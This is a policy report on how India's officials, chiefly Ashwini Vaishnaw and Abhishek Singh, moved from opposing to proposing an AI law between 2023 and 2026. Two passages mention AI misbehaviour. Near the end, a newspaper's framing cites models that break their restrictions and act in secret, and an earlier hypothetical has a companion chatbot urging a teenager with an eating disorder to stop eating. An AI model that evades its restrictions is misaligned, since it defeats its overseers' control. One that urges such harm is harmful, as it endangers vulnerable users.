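# Ashwini Vaishnaw and Abhishek Singh on AI regulation and safety, 2023 to 2026

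## The two officials, the summits and India's legal tools

Between 2023 and 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, and Abhishek Singh, the civil servant who ran the government's artificial intelligence (AI) programme, gave their views many times on whether India should regulate AI. In April 2023 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering an AI law. By 23 October 2026 he believed the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required one, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

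Both men worked in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), but they held different kinds of office, and a statement by Vaishnaw commits the government in a way that a remark by Singh does not. Indian officials use "regulation" for anything from a voluntary framework to an act of Parliament, so a minister can oppose a new law and tighten the existing rules in the same year without contradiction.

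### The minister and the civil servant

Vaishnaw has headed MeitY since July 2021. He belongs to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and sits in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. AI is one part of a large job. When he attended the opening of a government AI conference in July 2024, he was also minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, according to the conference report *Global IndiaAI Summit 2024 kickstarted on July 3 2024 in New Delhi* (2024).

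Vaishnaw's answers to questions from members of Parliament are the most formal statements of his position, though not always the clearest. On 6 December 2024 Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government was planning a law to regulate AI and, if not, why not. In his reply, printed in the Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw did not say whether a law was planned. He described India's place in international AI rankings, the risks of AI (hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes), the laws already in force and two expert committees.

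Singh is a career civil servant and did not answer to Parliament. In 1995 he joined the Indian Administrative Service, the corps that fills most senior government posts. In late 2023 he led the National e-Governance Division, a MeitY body that works on digital public services. By July 2024 he was an Additional Secretary in the ministry, one rank below its top civil servant. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’* lists two jobs he later held alongside that rank: chief executive of IndiaAI and director general of the National Informatics Centre, the government's information technology service.

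Singh's post at the IndiaAI Mission made him a public voice on AI. The government launched the mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) to fund computing power, datasets, Indian models, skills and safety work. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the mission had pooled more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for start-ups and universities to share, and had chosen twelve teams to build Indian models. Singh told Swissnex, Switzerland's science and innovation network, in an interview that private companies invest in the chips and the government gives incentives to the people who use them (*Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*).

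Singh therefore spoke about regulation as the head of a spending programme that needed Indian firms to build and adopt AI. He also had a hand in policy, and was among the officials present when the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, according to NeGD's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). His interviews are good evidence of the ministry's thinking at the time, but they could not settle what the government would do next.

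On 31 March 2026 a cabinet committee ordered Singh's transfer to the post of director general of the National Testing Agency, the Ministry of Education body that runs national entrance examinations. Business Today (2026) noted that the order came a month after the New Delhi AI summit, which had drawn criticism for poor logistics and security. The timing is weak evidence that the move was a rebuke, because the committee filled several other senior posts at the same time, including the top jobs in the broadcasting and mining ministries. The committee named no successor at MeitY. On 5 June 2026 the IndiaAI Mission announced that Saurabh Vijay, head of India's national identity number authority, had joined as chief executive, with Sudeep Shrivastava of MeitY as chief operating officer. When Vaishnaw called for a law in October, Singh had been out of the ministry for more than six months.

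Statements by two colleagues, Rajeev Chandrasekhar and S. Krishnan, are easily misattributed to Vaishnaw or Singh. Chandrasekhar was the junior minister for electronics and IT until 2024 and spoke for India on AI at home and abroad. Jitin Prasada held the post by July of that year. Krishnan was the ministry's Secretary, its most senior civil servant, and therefore Singh's superior. He still held the post when the New Delhi summit closed in February 2026.

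### Who represented India at the summits

Much of the international debate on AI policy in these years took place around a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Leaders from 28 countries and the European Union (EU) signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a call for developers to submit such models for safety testing, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for CSIS, a Washington research centre.

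Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, spoke for India there. IndiaAI (2023) reported in its official account that he took part in two ministerial round tables and that Singh, then head of the National e-Governance Division, also attended. The account does not mention Vaishnaw. Chandrasekhar told the meeting that AI should follow principles of "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms". Indian ministers had long used these terms for social media, and they fitted a summit on frontier models only loosely, because a company that trains a powerful model may not run a platform.

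Two government records of the second summit, which South Korea and Britain held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, do not show whether Vaishnaw or Singh attended. *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the British government's list of participants, lists India but gives no names. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, places India at the ministers' sessions on 22 May, also without naming anyone.

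At the AI Seoul Summit, India signed the ministerial statement but not the leaders' declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that ten countries and the EU signed the declaration on the first day, together with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. On the second day, India, 26 other countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity. The annex mattered because its signatories meant to link their AI safety institutes, government bodies with technical expertise in AI risk, into a network. India had no such institute until it announced one in January 2025.

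The Seoul summit also widened the agenda by adding innovation and inclusivity to safety. Allen and Adamson saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted a meeting that had been distinctive for its focus on safety. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at the next summit. The wider agenda suited India, whose officials had stressed access to AI and its uses in public services from the start.

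Prime Minister Narendra Modi represented India at the Paris summit in February 2025 and co-chaired it with President Emmanuel Macron of France. Krishnan and the Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, explained the results to the press. The Tribune's *India keen on innovation driven AI, its responsible use* quotes Krishnan as saying that the emphasis was on "innovation-driven AI" and that India had endorsed the leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Krishnan also announced that India would host the next summit.

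The AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) puts attendance at about 600,000 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries; Singh's figure was over 500,000. Vaishnaw led the closing press conference and summarised the outcomes, with Prasada and Krishnan beside him, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026). Singh had worked on the preparations, which he said began in July 2025 and included around 600 preliminary events, about 500 of them in India.

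The participants adopted a declaration, and Singh told Swissnex in March that 92 countries had endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. He called bringing such different governments together a major achievement, and the breadth of support is unusual. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 91 "countries and organisations" on 24 February, up from 88 three days earlier, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. A copy of the declaration published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026), lists 89 endorsers, including two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so the list seems to have been made between the ministry's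 two counts. Singh included the EU in his 92 "countries", and the number of states was probably about 90.

The declaration requires little of its signatories. It has seven themes, from access to computing power to energy use and job training, and under nearly all of them the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" some platform or set of principles that the text describes as voluntary. The passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". Its main product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries may adapt as they like. The declaration has no counterpart to Bletchley's call for developers to submit their models for testing. The soft wording surely helps explain Singh's broad coalition, since a government gives up nothing by signing. Singh hoped that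 the next summit, in Geneva, would produce a framework for shared global computing power, which the participants would have to fund.

### From guidelines to statute

The declaration does not bind India, so any enforceable duty on an AI company has to come from Indian law. The government has four tools, which differ in who makes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

Guidelines are the weakest of these tools. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. Ignoring them is not itself illegal, though a company that does so may break an existing law that they restate. Companies and regulators can learn from them what the government regards as good conduct, and perhaps what it might later make compulsory.

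An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies how it interprets their existing duties. For example, a ministry might tell social media companies that an existing ban on impersonation also covers AI-generated voices. The letter creates no new duty, and a court may disagree with the ministry's interpretation. But a company that rejects that interpretation takes a legal risk, so an advisory can change companies' behaviour well before any court has considered it.

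Notified rules are legally binding. Parliament passes an act that lets the government fill in details, and the government then publishes the rules in the official gazette without needing a new bill. The most important rules for AI so far are the IT Rules of 2021, which the government made under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act). They set the duties of intermediaries, which are services that carry or host other people's content, such as social media platforms. In the December 2024 reply, Vaishnaw noted that the government had already amended them in October 2022 and April 2023. Rules appeal to a ministry because it can revise them much faster than Parliament can pass a law, but they must stay within the act that authorises them.

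The IT Rules get their force from safe harbour, the protection that section 79 of the IT Act gives an intermediary against liability for what its users post. A platform keeps this protection only while it meets its legal duties. For example, someone might upload a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, in which a schoolteacher appears to confess to taking bribes from parents. The uploader is the wrongdoer, and the platform has a defence if the teacher sues it, because a user posted the clip. But the rules require the platform to act quickly to remove prohibited deepfakes, so if the teacher complains and it does nothing, it loses that defence. The teacher can then sue both the platform and the uploader for defamation, and if the video also breaks a criminal law, prosecutors can consider a case against the company. Vaishnaw told the Rajya Sabha that such an intermediary becomes liable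 for "consequential action or prosecution" under whatever law applies.

A platform that loses safe harbour is therefore not fined or automatically guilty. The teacher still has to prove defamation, which may take years in a slow court. The danger for a large platform is that ignoring thousands of complaints could leave it with thousands of cases to defend on their merits. The threat matters much less to some AI companies. A firm that sells a bank a model for deciding who gets a loan hosts no users' posts, so safe harbour is irrelevant if the model makes a biased decision.

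For cases outside the reach of the IT Rules, officials usually cite the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It requires organisations that handle digital personal data to safeguard it, and gives rights to the people the data describes. In the loan example, the Act would govern how the bank handles an applicant's records, but it largely wouldn't cover whether the model's decision was fair. In December 2025 the government was still pointing to the IT Act and data protection law as answers to many AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

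Both of these are statutes, or acts of Parliament, the strongest of the four tools. Only a statute could set up a new AI regulator with its own powers, or put duties on model developers that no existing act covers. Statutes are also the slowest to make and the hardest to correct, which is a problem when the technology changes within months. A government normally drafts a bill and takes it through both houses, and it may first publish a consultation paper setting out possible rules for public comment. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised such a paper on AI within a month. The ministry had missed that deadline by 6 December, when Hindustan Times published *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

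## Whether India needs a separate AI law

Vaishnaw rejected an AI law in April 2023, set conditions for one in 2024 and 2025, and began to argue for one in June 2026. He never permanently ruled out a law, and he has not given a date for a bill.

### The reply of April 2023

In a written answer on 5 April 2023, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Deccan Herald. He was replying to Shyam Singh Yadav, a member who had asked about steps to regulate AI's growth. ChatGPT had been released four months earlier. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reports that Sridhar Vembu, the head of the Indian software company Zoho, had urged the government to regulate AI a few days before Vaishnaw's answer. Vembu warned that millions of jobs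 were at risk and that the technology could be catastrophic for humanity.

Vaishnaw acknowledged that AI carried risks, including biased and discriminatory decisions, violations of privacy, a lack of transparency, and doubt about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. These concerns were already in the government's National Strategy for AI of June 2018. In response to them, he said government agencies were standardising responsible AI and promoting good practice, and he cited papers by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Much of the rest of the reply described computing projects, including a shared 200-petaflop machine for research labs and start-ups.

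Good practice can help a bank test a lending model for bias, but only courts and legislatures can decide who is liable when the model harms someone. Vaishnaw's remedy therefore did not address the legal problem he had named. The best defence of his reply is that in April 2023 Parliament had very little experience of such harm to guide legislation, and judges could apply ordinary law to the early cases.

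The refusal was also narrower than the headlines suggested. It covered only a new law and the "growth" of AI, which was the subject of Yadav's question, and it described only what the government was considering at the time. MeitY could still tighten platforms' duties under the IT Rules, which it amended the same month.

### The permission rule of March 2024

Eleven months later, without any new law, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before releasing some AI models. An answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, prompted the demand. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist, and posted online its reply that some experts had characterised his policies that way. Gemini gave more guarded answers to the same question about other leaders. Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, replied that the output broke the IT Rules and several provisions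 of criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

MeitY's advisory of 1 March 2024 told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. They also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, label synthetic content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, and send the ministry a status report within 15 days. MeitY did not define either term. Every chatbot gets some facts wrong, so an official could have applied the permission rule to all of them. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed that month, does not require companies to get government permission before releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

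Start-up founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. Google could wait for an official's decision, but a small company might run out of money first, and MeitY had set neither criteria for permission nor a deadline for granting it. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that the permission rule applied only to large platforms and that start-ups were exempt, although the advisory contained no such exemption.

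Lawyers questioned whether MeitY had the power to make this demand, and they seem to have been right. An advisory can only interpret existing duties. The IT Act does not set up a licence for AI models, so requiring permission before a model's release is a new duty. No court ruled on the point before MeitY changed the text.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped both the permission rule and the status report. Companies could now offer an under-tested or unreliable model as long as they warned users about its possible errors. On a literal reading, a start-up with a half-tested chatbot for farmers no longer needed the government's consent, only a warning notice. Platforms still had to label synthetic content.

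Chandrasekhar did most of the public explaining, and his remarks are poor evidence of what Vaishnaw or Singh thought. But Vaishnaw headed the ministry that sent both letters, and they complicate his case against a statute. Companies had faced heavy demands even without an AI law. A statute could have stated who needed permission, on what grounds officials could refuse it and where a company could appeal. Relying on letters did let MeitY correct its mistake in two weeks, which Parliament could hardly have done, but it would also let the ministry bring the rule back just as quickly.

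### Conditions for a law, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Chandrasekhar had also promised a draft framework for regulating AI by June or July. In July, Vaishnaw gave no such date. At the Global IndiaAI Summit on 3 July, he said that countries worldwide recognised the threats from AI as well as its potential (Hindustan Times, 2024). He told reporters there that discussions on regulation were continuing, that they would require a political consensus, and that all sections of society must first understand the technology. "Only then should we approach legal action," he said, according to Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*.

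Vaishnaw may have sought consensus out of practical need as well as principle, since the general election a month earlier had left his party dependent on its coalition partners. But as a condition for a law, consensus was too vague to test. He did not say which parties had to agree or how anyone would know that society understood AI well enough, so he could have declared the condition met at any time or never.

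Vaishnaw gave Parliament two different answers that December. On 6 December, when Rajeev Shukla asked in the Rajya Sabha whether a law was planned, he pointed to existing laws and left the question open. On 11 December he told the Lok Sabha more directly that the government was "open to the idea" of regulating AI, but he said this would take a good deal of consensus and did not promise a law.

By September 2025 he had a more useful test. The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025) reports that, when he announced that the AI Governance Guidelines would soon be ready, he said the parts of the framework needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, while the rest stayed voluntary. Under this test the government would have to show that people were in danger and that voluntary measures did not protect them. In October he told the NDTV World Summit in Delhi that rules on deepfakes would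 come "very soon". NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025) also quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law". He wanted technical tools alongside legal ones, so he was arguing against relying on a law alone and did not rule one out.

Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, was more reluctant. When MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025, he said innovation was the current priority and legislation would come only when necessary, according to Gupta's *AI regulation in India when necessary, says IT secretary; innovation current priority*. On 16 December he told an industry meeting that India already had many laws and that he was always inclined to avoid a new one unless "absolutely necessary", according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*.

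Three days later the government took a similar view in the Rajya Sabha, saying that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators and did not need a single cross-sector law at that stage, EconoTimes reports. This was a narrower refusal than the one in April 2023, because it applied only for the time being and left room for a law on one problem, such as deepfakes. But the government still listed nearly the same harms, including bias, discrimination and a lack of transparency, and still held that it had the legal means to deal with them.

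### The change in June and July 2026

Vaishnaw abandoned that position less than six months later. "I do think there is a requirement for a new law," he told a news agency, as quoted on 10 June in exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). He said the ministry was discussing it with industry and wanted innovation to continue while citizens stayed safe. His June statement came four months before the October remarks that EconoTimes treated as the change in the government's position.

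The reason he gave in June was that the world of AI is very different from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. This is a fair argument for new legislation, but it doesn't explain the timing well. The Act was already 22 years old when he told Yadav that no law was under consideration, and the government was still relying on it in December 2025.

It was also unclear what kind of law he had in mind. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Nadkarni (2026) wrote that the interview seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance. Nadkarni suggested that the AI provisions might go into a revision of the IT Act that had been in preparation for some time. A revised IT Act could create the same duties as a separate AI law, so what the duties are matters more than which law contains them.

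Krishnan followed the minister, but more cautiously. At a cybersecurity event on 3 July, he said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the first concerns about AI. Kumar's (2026) *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* quotes him as adding, "We may need to make a new law." He gave no timetable. He also warned that drafting a law is a structured process, according to The Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI*. According to Nadkarni, writing in August, Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting.

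The Indian Express reported on 22 July that MeitY was examining a standalone statute. A summary of that report, Anantam IAS's *India’s Emerging AI Law* (2026), lists four matters under study:

- limits on how far AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may act without a person's approval
- consent for the synthetic use of someone's face or voice
- the division of liability for what a model does
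- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test high-impact products under supervision

The ministry published no draft bill, and any of these could still fall away.

Cyber risk is the most likely cause of the change, although the evidence is circumstantial. In early June the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until the end of the month to assess their defences against cyberattacks that use frontier AI. On 5 June one of its deputy governors confirmed that the government and financial regulators were discussing models in the class of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Vaishnaw's interview appeared five days later, and Krishnan mentioned AI and cybersecurity together when he raised the idea of a law. But Vaishnaw did not cite Mythos or any other model as his reason.

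### What existing law leaves out

The strongest evidence for the government's position of December 2025 is that regulators and courts have acted on AI without a separate law. On 24 June 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI systems they buy from other companies. If the guidance takes effect, a bank that uses another company's model to decide on loans will have to answer to the Reserve Bank for how it manages that model. Courts have also acted on deepfakes. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-generated material that falsely linked Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister, to impropriety over an ethanol programme.

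These examples also show the limits of existing law. The judges in the Gadkari case asked why platforms had no effective process for removing clearly abusive material without victims having to go to court. Unlike a cabinet minister, most people can't hire lawyers within days. Still, MeitY can deal with much of this problem by amending the IT Rules. In February 2026, it amended them to give platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content flagged by a court or competent authority.

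The gap is wider for companies that make AI models and chatbots. In the parliamentary session that began in July 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, asked whether chatbot services count as intermediaries and can claim safe harbour. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, answered that it depends on the nature of the service and on what the AI system does. A chatbot's maker has the protection of safe harbour, and must follow the IT Rules to keep it, only if the chatbot is an intermediary. Prasada's answer may well be correct in law, but it means that a company cannot be sure of its position until a court decides.

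Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a teenager with an eating disorder to stop eating. The chatbot wrote the messages itself, so there is no other user to blame. Data protection law covers what the company does with the teenager's information, and the case is outside the central bank's remit. The parents might try consumer law, but they would struggle to find an Indian statute that spells out what the company should have done to prevent the harm, a duty that Parliament could write into law.

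Companies also face a scattered set of requirements. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a 21-page guide by the law firm AZB & Partners, has separate headings for MeitY, the competition authority, the securities regulator, the central bank, the national computer emergency team, and the courts and other bodies. Nadkarni argues that a central law might bring some structure to these requirements. It might equally add another layer, unless the government also decides which existing rules the law would replace.

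The case for a new law is good where a model's developer causes the harm or an AI agent acts with little supervision, because existing legal duties fit those cases badly. It is much weaker for deepfakes, where the law already forbids most of the harmful content and the main difficulty is enforcing it quickly.

### The late consultation paper

Vaishnaw nevertheless gave deepfakes a prominent place when he announced the consultation paper on 8 October 2026, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. He said that the time had come for a regulatory framework and that the paper's most important subject would be safety in the use of AI. He called deepfakes a "nuisance" that could cause huge problems in society, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper would also cover cybersecurity, other harms to users,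 psychological disorders, worker training and the inclusion of every section of society. He said industry would have to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks.

This list is very broad. A law can forbid a company from releasing a dangerous product, but training workers mostly requires public spending. The plan also leaves industry's responsibility largely undefined. It could mean a legal liability that companies cannot pass on to their users, or a request that they regulate themselves.

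Vaishnaw did not promise a bill that day. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, quotes him as saying that the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" and that a law alone could not regulate the technology. IANS reported that he said "I will request the department" to produce the paper, which raises a doubt about the deadline. If he was only then asking for it, a month was very little time to write it and clear it with other ministries. Some of the work may have existed, however, since Krishnan had announced the start of drafting in July.

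On 23 October he went further at the NDTV World Summit, saying that the risks warranted a law and additional regulation. At the summit a year earlier, he had argued that a law alone would not be enough. He said the government would seek the views of experts, citizens and companies, and that AI must always remain under human control, according to Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026). He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. The paper was now due in the "coming weeks", with no date given, although half of the promised month had passed.

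Vaishnaw did not explain what had pushed the risks over the threshold. Andhrajyothy presented his speech in the context of worldwide concern about AI models that break their restrictions and act in secret, and of calls for regulation from the heads of AI companies. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the newspaper, not from Vaishnaw. The design of a law would depend on the cause. If the cause was models that can break into computer systems, the obvious response is to test them before release and control access to them, but that would do little about a deepfake made with an ordinary app.

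The ministry came closer to naming a cause when it explained why the paper was late. On 6 December, four weeks after the deadline, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement came too late to explain the missed deadline, but it gave the ministry a good reason to look at the draft again.

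MeitY's explanation would be more convincing for a bill than for a consultation paper. A bill that misjudges the technology could bind companies for years, whereas the ministry can revise a consultation paper's proposals after reading the comments. AI models will also keep improving, so if each advance justifies another delay, the government will never publish anything.

The delay is only weak evidence that Vaishnaw has changed his mind. His ministry often misses its own target dates. He had hoped to release the AI Governance Guidelines by 28 September 2025, but they appeared more than five weeks later. As of 6 December 2026, the consultation paper was not yet that late.

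## Innovation first and regulation of harm only

Until June 2026 the ministry's case for limiting AI regulation was mainly economic. Singh made that case most fully on 7 October 2025, speaking remotely to an AI governance conference organised by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. He said that India's main strengths were its AI talent and its start-ups, and that if regulation took over "at this stage" it might help big tech and hold back Indian companies and researchers. India would therefore regulate only the harm that AI causes, through each sector's own regulator, according to The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*.

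Singh had presented much of this argument at an advertising conference in Mumbai in March 2025. He said the government did not share the EU's view that AI needed legislation at that stage, because strict rules would raise compliance costs for start-ups and researchers. Existing laws could deal with current risks such as deepfakes and misinformation, according to Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don’t feel the need for stringent regulations* (2025).

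In September 2025, at the launch of two NITI Aayog reports, Vaishnaw said that India balances regulation and innovation, but that "whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation". He contrasted this with Europe, which he saw as tilting towards laws and regulatory bodies, according to Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* also quotes him: "Technology should be allowed to evolve first. Regulatory structures can follow."

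Singh was predicting who would gain from early rules, which evidence could disprove, while Vaishnaw was choosing between two goals. Someone could accept Singh's prediction and still think that protecting people from a biased or dangerous system is worth some lost growth. One of the reports launched that day estimated that adopting AI could add $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion to India's economy by 2035, which helps explain the preference for innovation. But the estimate does not show how much of that gain a law would prevent.

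### Three meanings of "regulating only harm"

The phrase could describe any of three policies:

- **No rules on the technology:** a company may train and release a model without any duties specific to AI.
- **Rules on uses:** a bank or hospital that relies on AI for sensitive decisions must meet certain standards, perhaps before it starts.
- **Rules only after harm:** the authorities step in once AI has hurt someone.

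Singh seems to have wanted regulation of AI uses to begin before anyone was hurt, although his October remark that a sector's regulator would act if an AI application harmed people sounds like waiting for harm. In March he had compared AI to road traffic, where vehicles need certificates and drivers need licences, and said that regulators would evaluate AI tools in high-risk areas such as healthcare before anyone deployed them. In June he said India's "light-touch regulation" aimed to prevent harm, according to Telangana Today's *India’s approach to AI regulation is pro-innovation* (2025).

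This position is easier to defend than the slogan, but it weakens his economic argument. A start-up making software to read chest X-rays would have to pay for an evaluation before its first sale, which is the kind of compliance cost he disliked in the EU's rules.

Singh called the EU's AI Act one of the most stringent frameworks in the world, and it goes much further than anything in India. Yet most of it also regulates uses of AI. For example, the Act treats judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the developer of such a system must assess and document it before selling it, and a bank using it must have people oversee it. The Act also puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, however customers use them. India differs mainly in leaving the rules to sector regulators, which mostly supervise the companies that use AI and have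 little power over those that build it.

### A rejected loan application

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants partly on their mobile phone use. A vegetable seller shares a phone with her family and tops it up in small amounts. She has always paid her suppliers on time, but the model gives her a low score and the bank turns her down.

Models of this kind can also help people like her. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) describes how lenders can use phone and utility records to assess people who have no credit history. But in November 2026 C. S. Setty, the chairman of State Bank of India, warned that biased AI could shut out rural, small and first-time borrowers, according to Rediff's *SBI Chairman Urges Financial Inclusion In AI Lending Systems* (2026).

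India has no rules on the technology itself, which might have required the model's developer to test it for bias before selling it to any bank. The Reserve Bank regulates how banks use it, and on 3 December 2026 it issued guidance on model risk, following a draft in June. A bank should have any model it buys independently validated, even if the seller vouches for it. A committee of the bank's board should approve high-risk models, and staff must be able to override or switch off an AI system, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. Good validation could find the problem with shared phones before the vegetable seller applies.

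If the law acted only after harm, a rejected loan applicant would have to start the case herself, perhaps with a complaint of poor service under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. She might not know that a model had scored her, and a single rejection proves very little. Evidence of bias lies in the pattern across thousands of applications, which the bank and its regulator can examine but she cannot. Waiting for complaints therefore works badly for unfair lending, even though a bank can often correct a wrongful rejection.

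The Reserve Bank's guidance supports Singh's preference for sector regulators, because officials who know banking set these standards without a new act of Parliament. But the guidance came almost 14 months after his speech. In October 2025 the Data Protection Act was not yet in force, and fairness audits for lending models were only a proposal, listed in Mondaq's *FREE-AI Committee Report* with other changes to the Reserve Bank's rules. The regulation of AI in finance that he described was then still largely a plan.

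Other sectors have weaker supervisors. For healthcare, Singh named the Indian Council of Medical Research, whose ethical guidelines on AI call for bias audits. But the council is mainly a research body, and the national drugs regulator licenses medical devices. Hiring has no dedicated regulator. If a recruitment model rejects an applicant because of a disability, the applicant has to bring a case under disability law and faces the same problem of proof as the vegetable seller.

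### How the Guidelines turned the argument into policy

Singh helped write the policy he was defending, as a member of the committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY set up the committee in July 2025 under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. Singh, Ravindran and two other members had also served on the Reserve Bank's committee. The MeitY committee adapted its seven principles from the Reserve Bank report: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable design, and safety and resilience.

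These principles were therefore written for an industry with a strong supervisor. The Reserve Bank licenses, inspects and can penalise banks, so they have good reason to take its principles seriously. A company that makes a companion chatbot has no such supervisor, so for it the same seven principles are little more than advice.

The committee's principle of innovation over restraint is also milder than Vaishnaw's tilt towards innovation. It puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when "all other things" are equal, so it serves as a tie-breaker. Vaishnaw's tilt applies whenever the two goals conflict, and other things are seldom equal then. If a bank could approve loans faster by skipping the bias test, his tilt seems to favour skipping it. The committee's principle does not settle the case, because skipping the test raises the risk to borrowers.

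The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI act "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. It wanted to govern AI applications through existing law and sector regulators, and advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they judged them necessary. But it also saw an "urgent need" to search existing laws for gaps. For example, it said AI models that read medical scans could be misused to get around the law against revealing the sex of a foetus, which Parliament passed to stop sex-selective abortion. The committee also wanted to amend the IT Act to clarify how it applies to developers, companies that deploy AI, and users. It doubted that safe harbour covers many systems that generate content.

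Most of the new duties on companies would be voluntary at first. They include codes of practice, audits and public reports on risk. The committee suggested rewarding companies that adopt them with government endorsements and access to regulatory sandboxes. Regulators could later make some of these measures compulsory. The weakness is that the companies most likely to volunteer already take care. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, written for an Indian defence think tank, argued that voluntary mechanisms should also be accountable. In practice, someone outside the company has to check whether it has kept its promises.

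When a system causes harm, the committee favoured "graded" liability, which depends on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took. In the loan example, a developer that hid a known bias would bear more liability than one that disclosed it to the bank. The committee also noted the Reserve Bank report's recommendation to tolerate first-time errors by financial firms, while insisting on the rule of law. Such tolerance is less suitable for a model's mistake than for a clerk's, because one fault in a model can lead to thousands of people being rejected before anyone notices.

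The committee proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators to coordinate this work, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and advised by a panel of experts and the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The group would set policy across the government, but only the existing regulators could enforce rules, so there would still be no one to act on a harm outside their remits.

In December 2025 the government said that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). This overstates their power, because the Guidelines are not binding and cannot forbid a company from deploying anything. The committee's action plan was to review the gaps and amend existing acts first, and it left new laws for emerging risks to the last stage.

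### Would early rules favour big tech?

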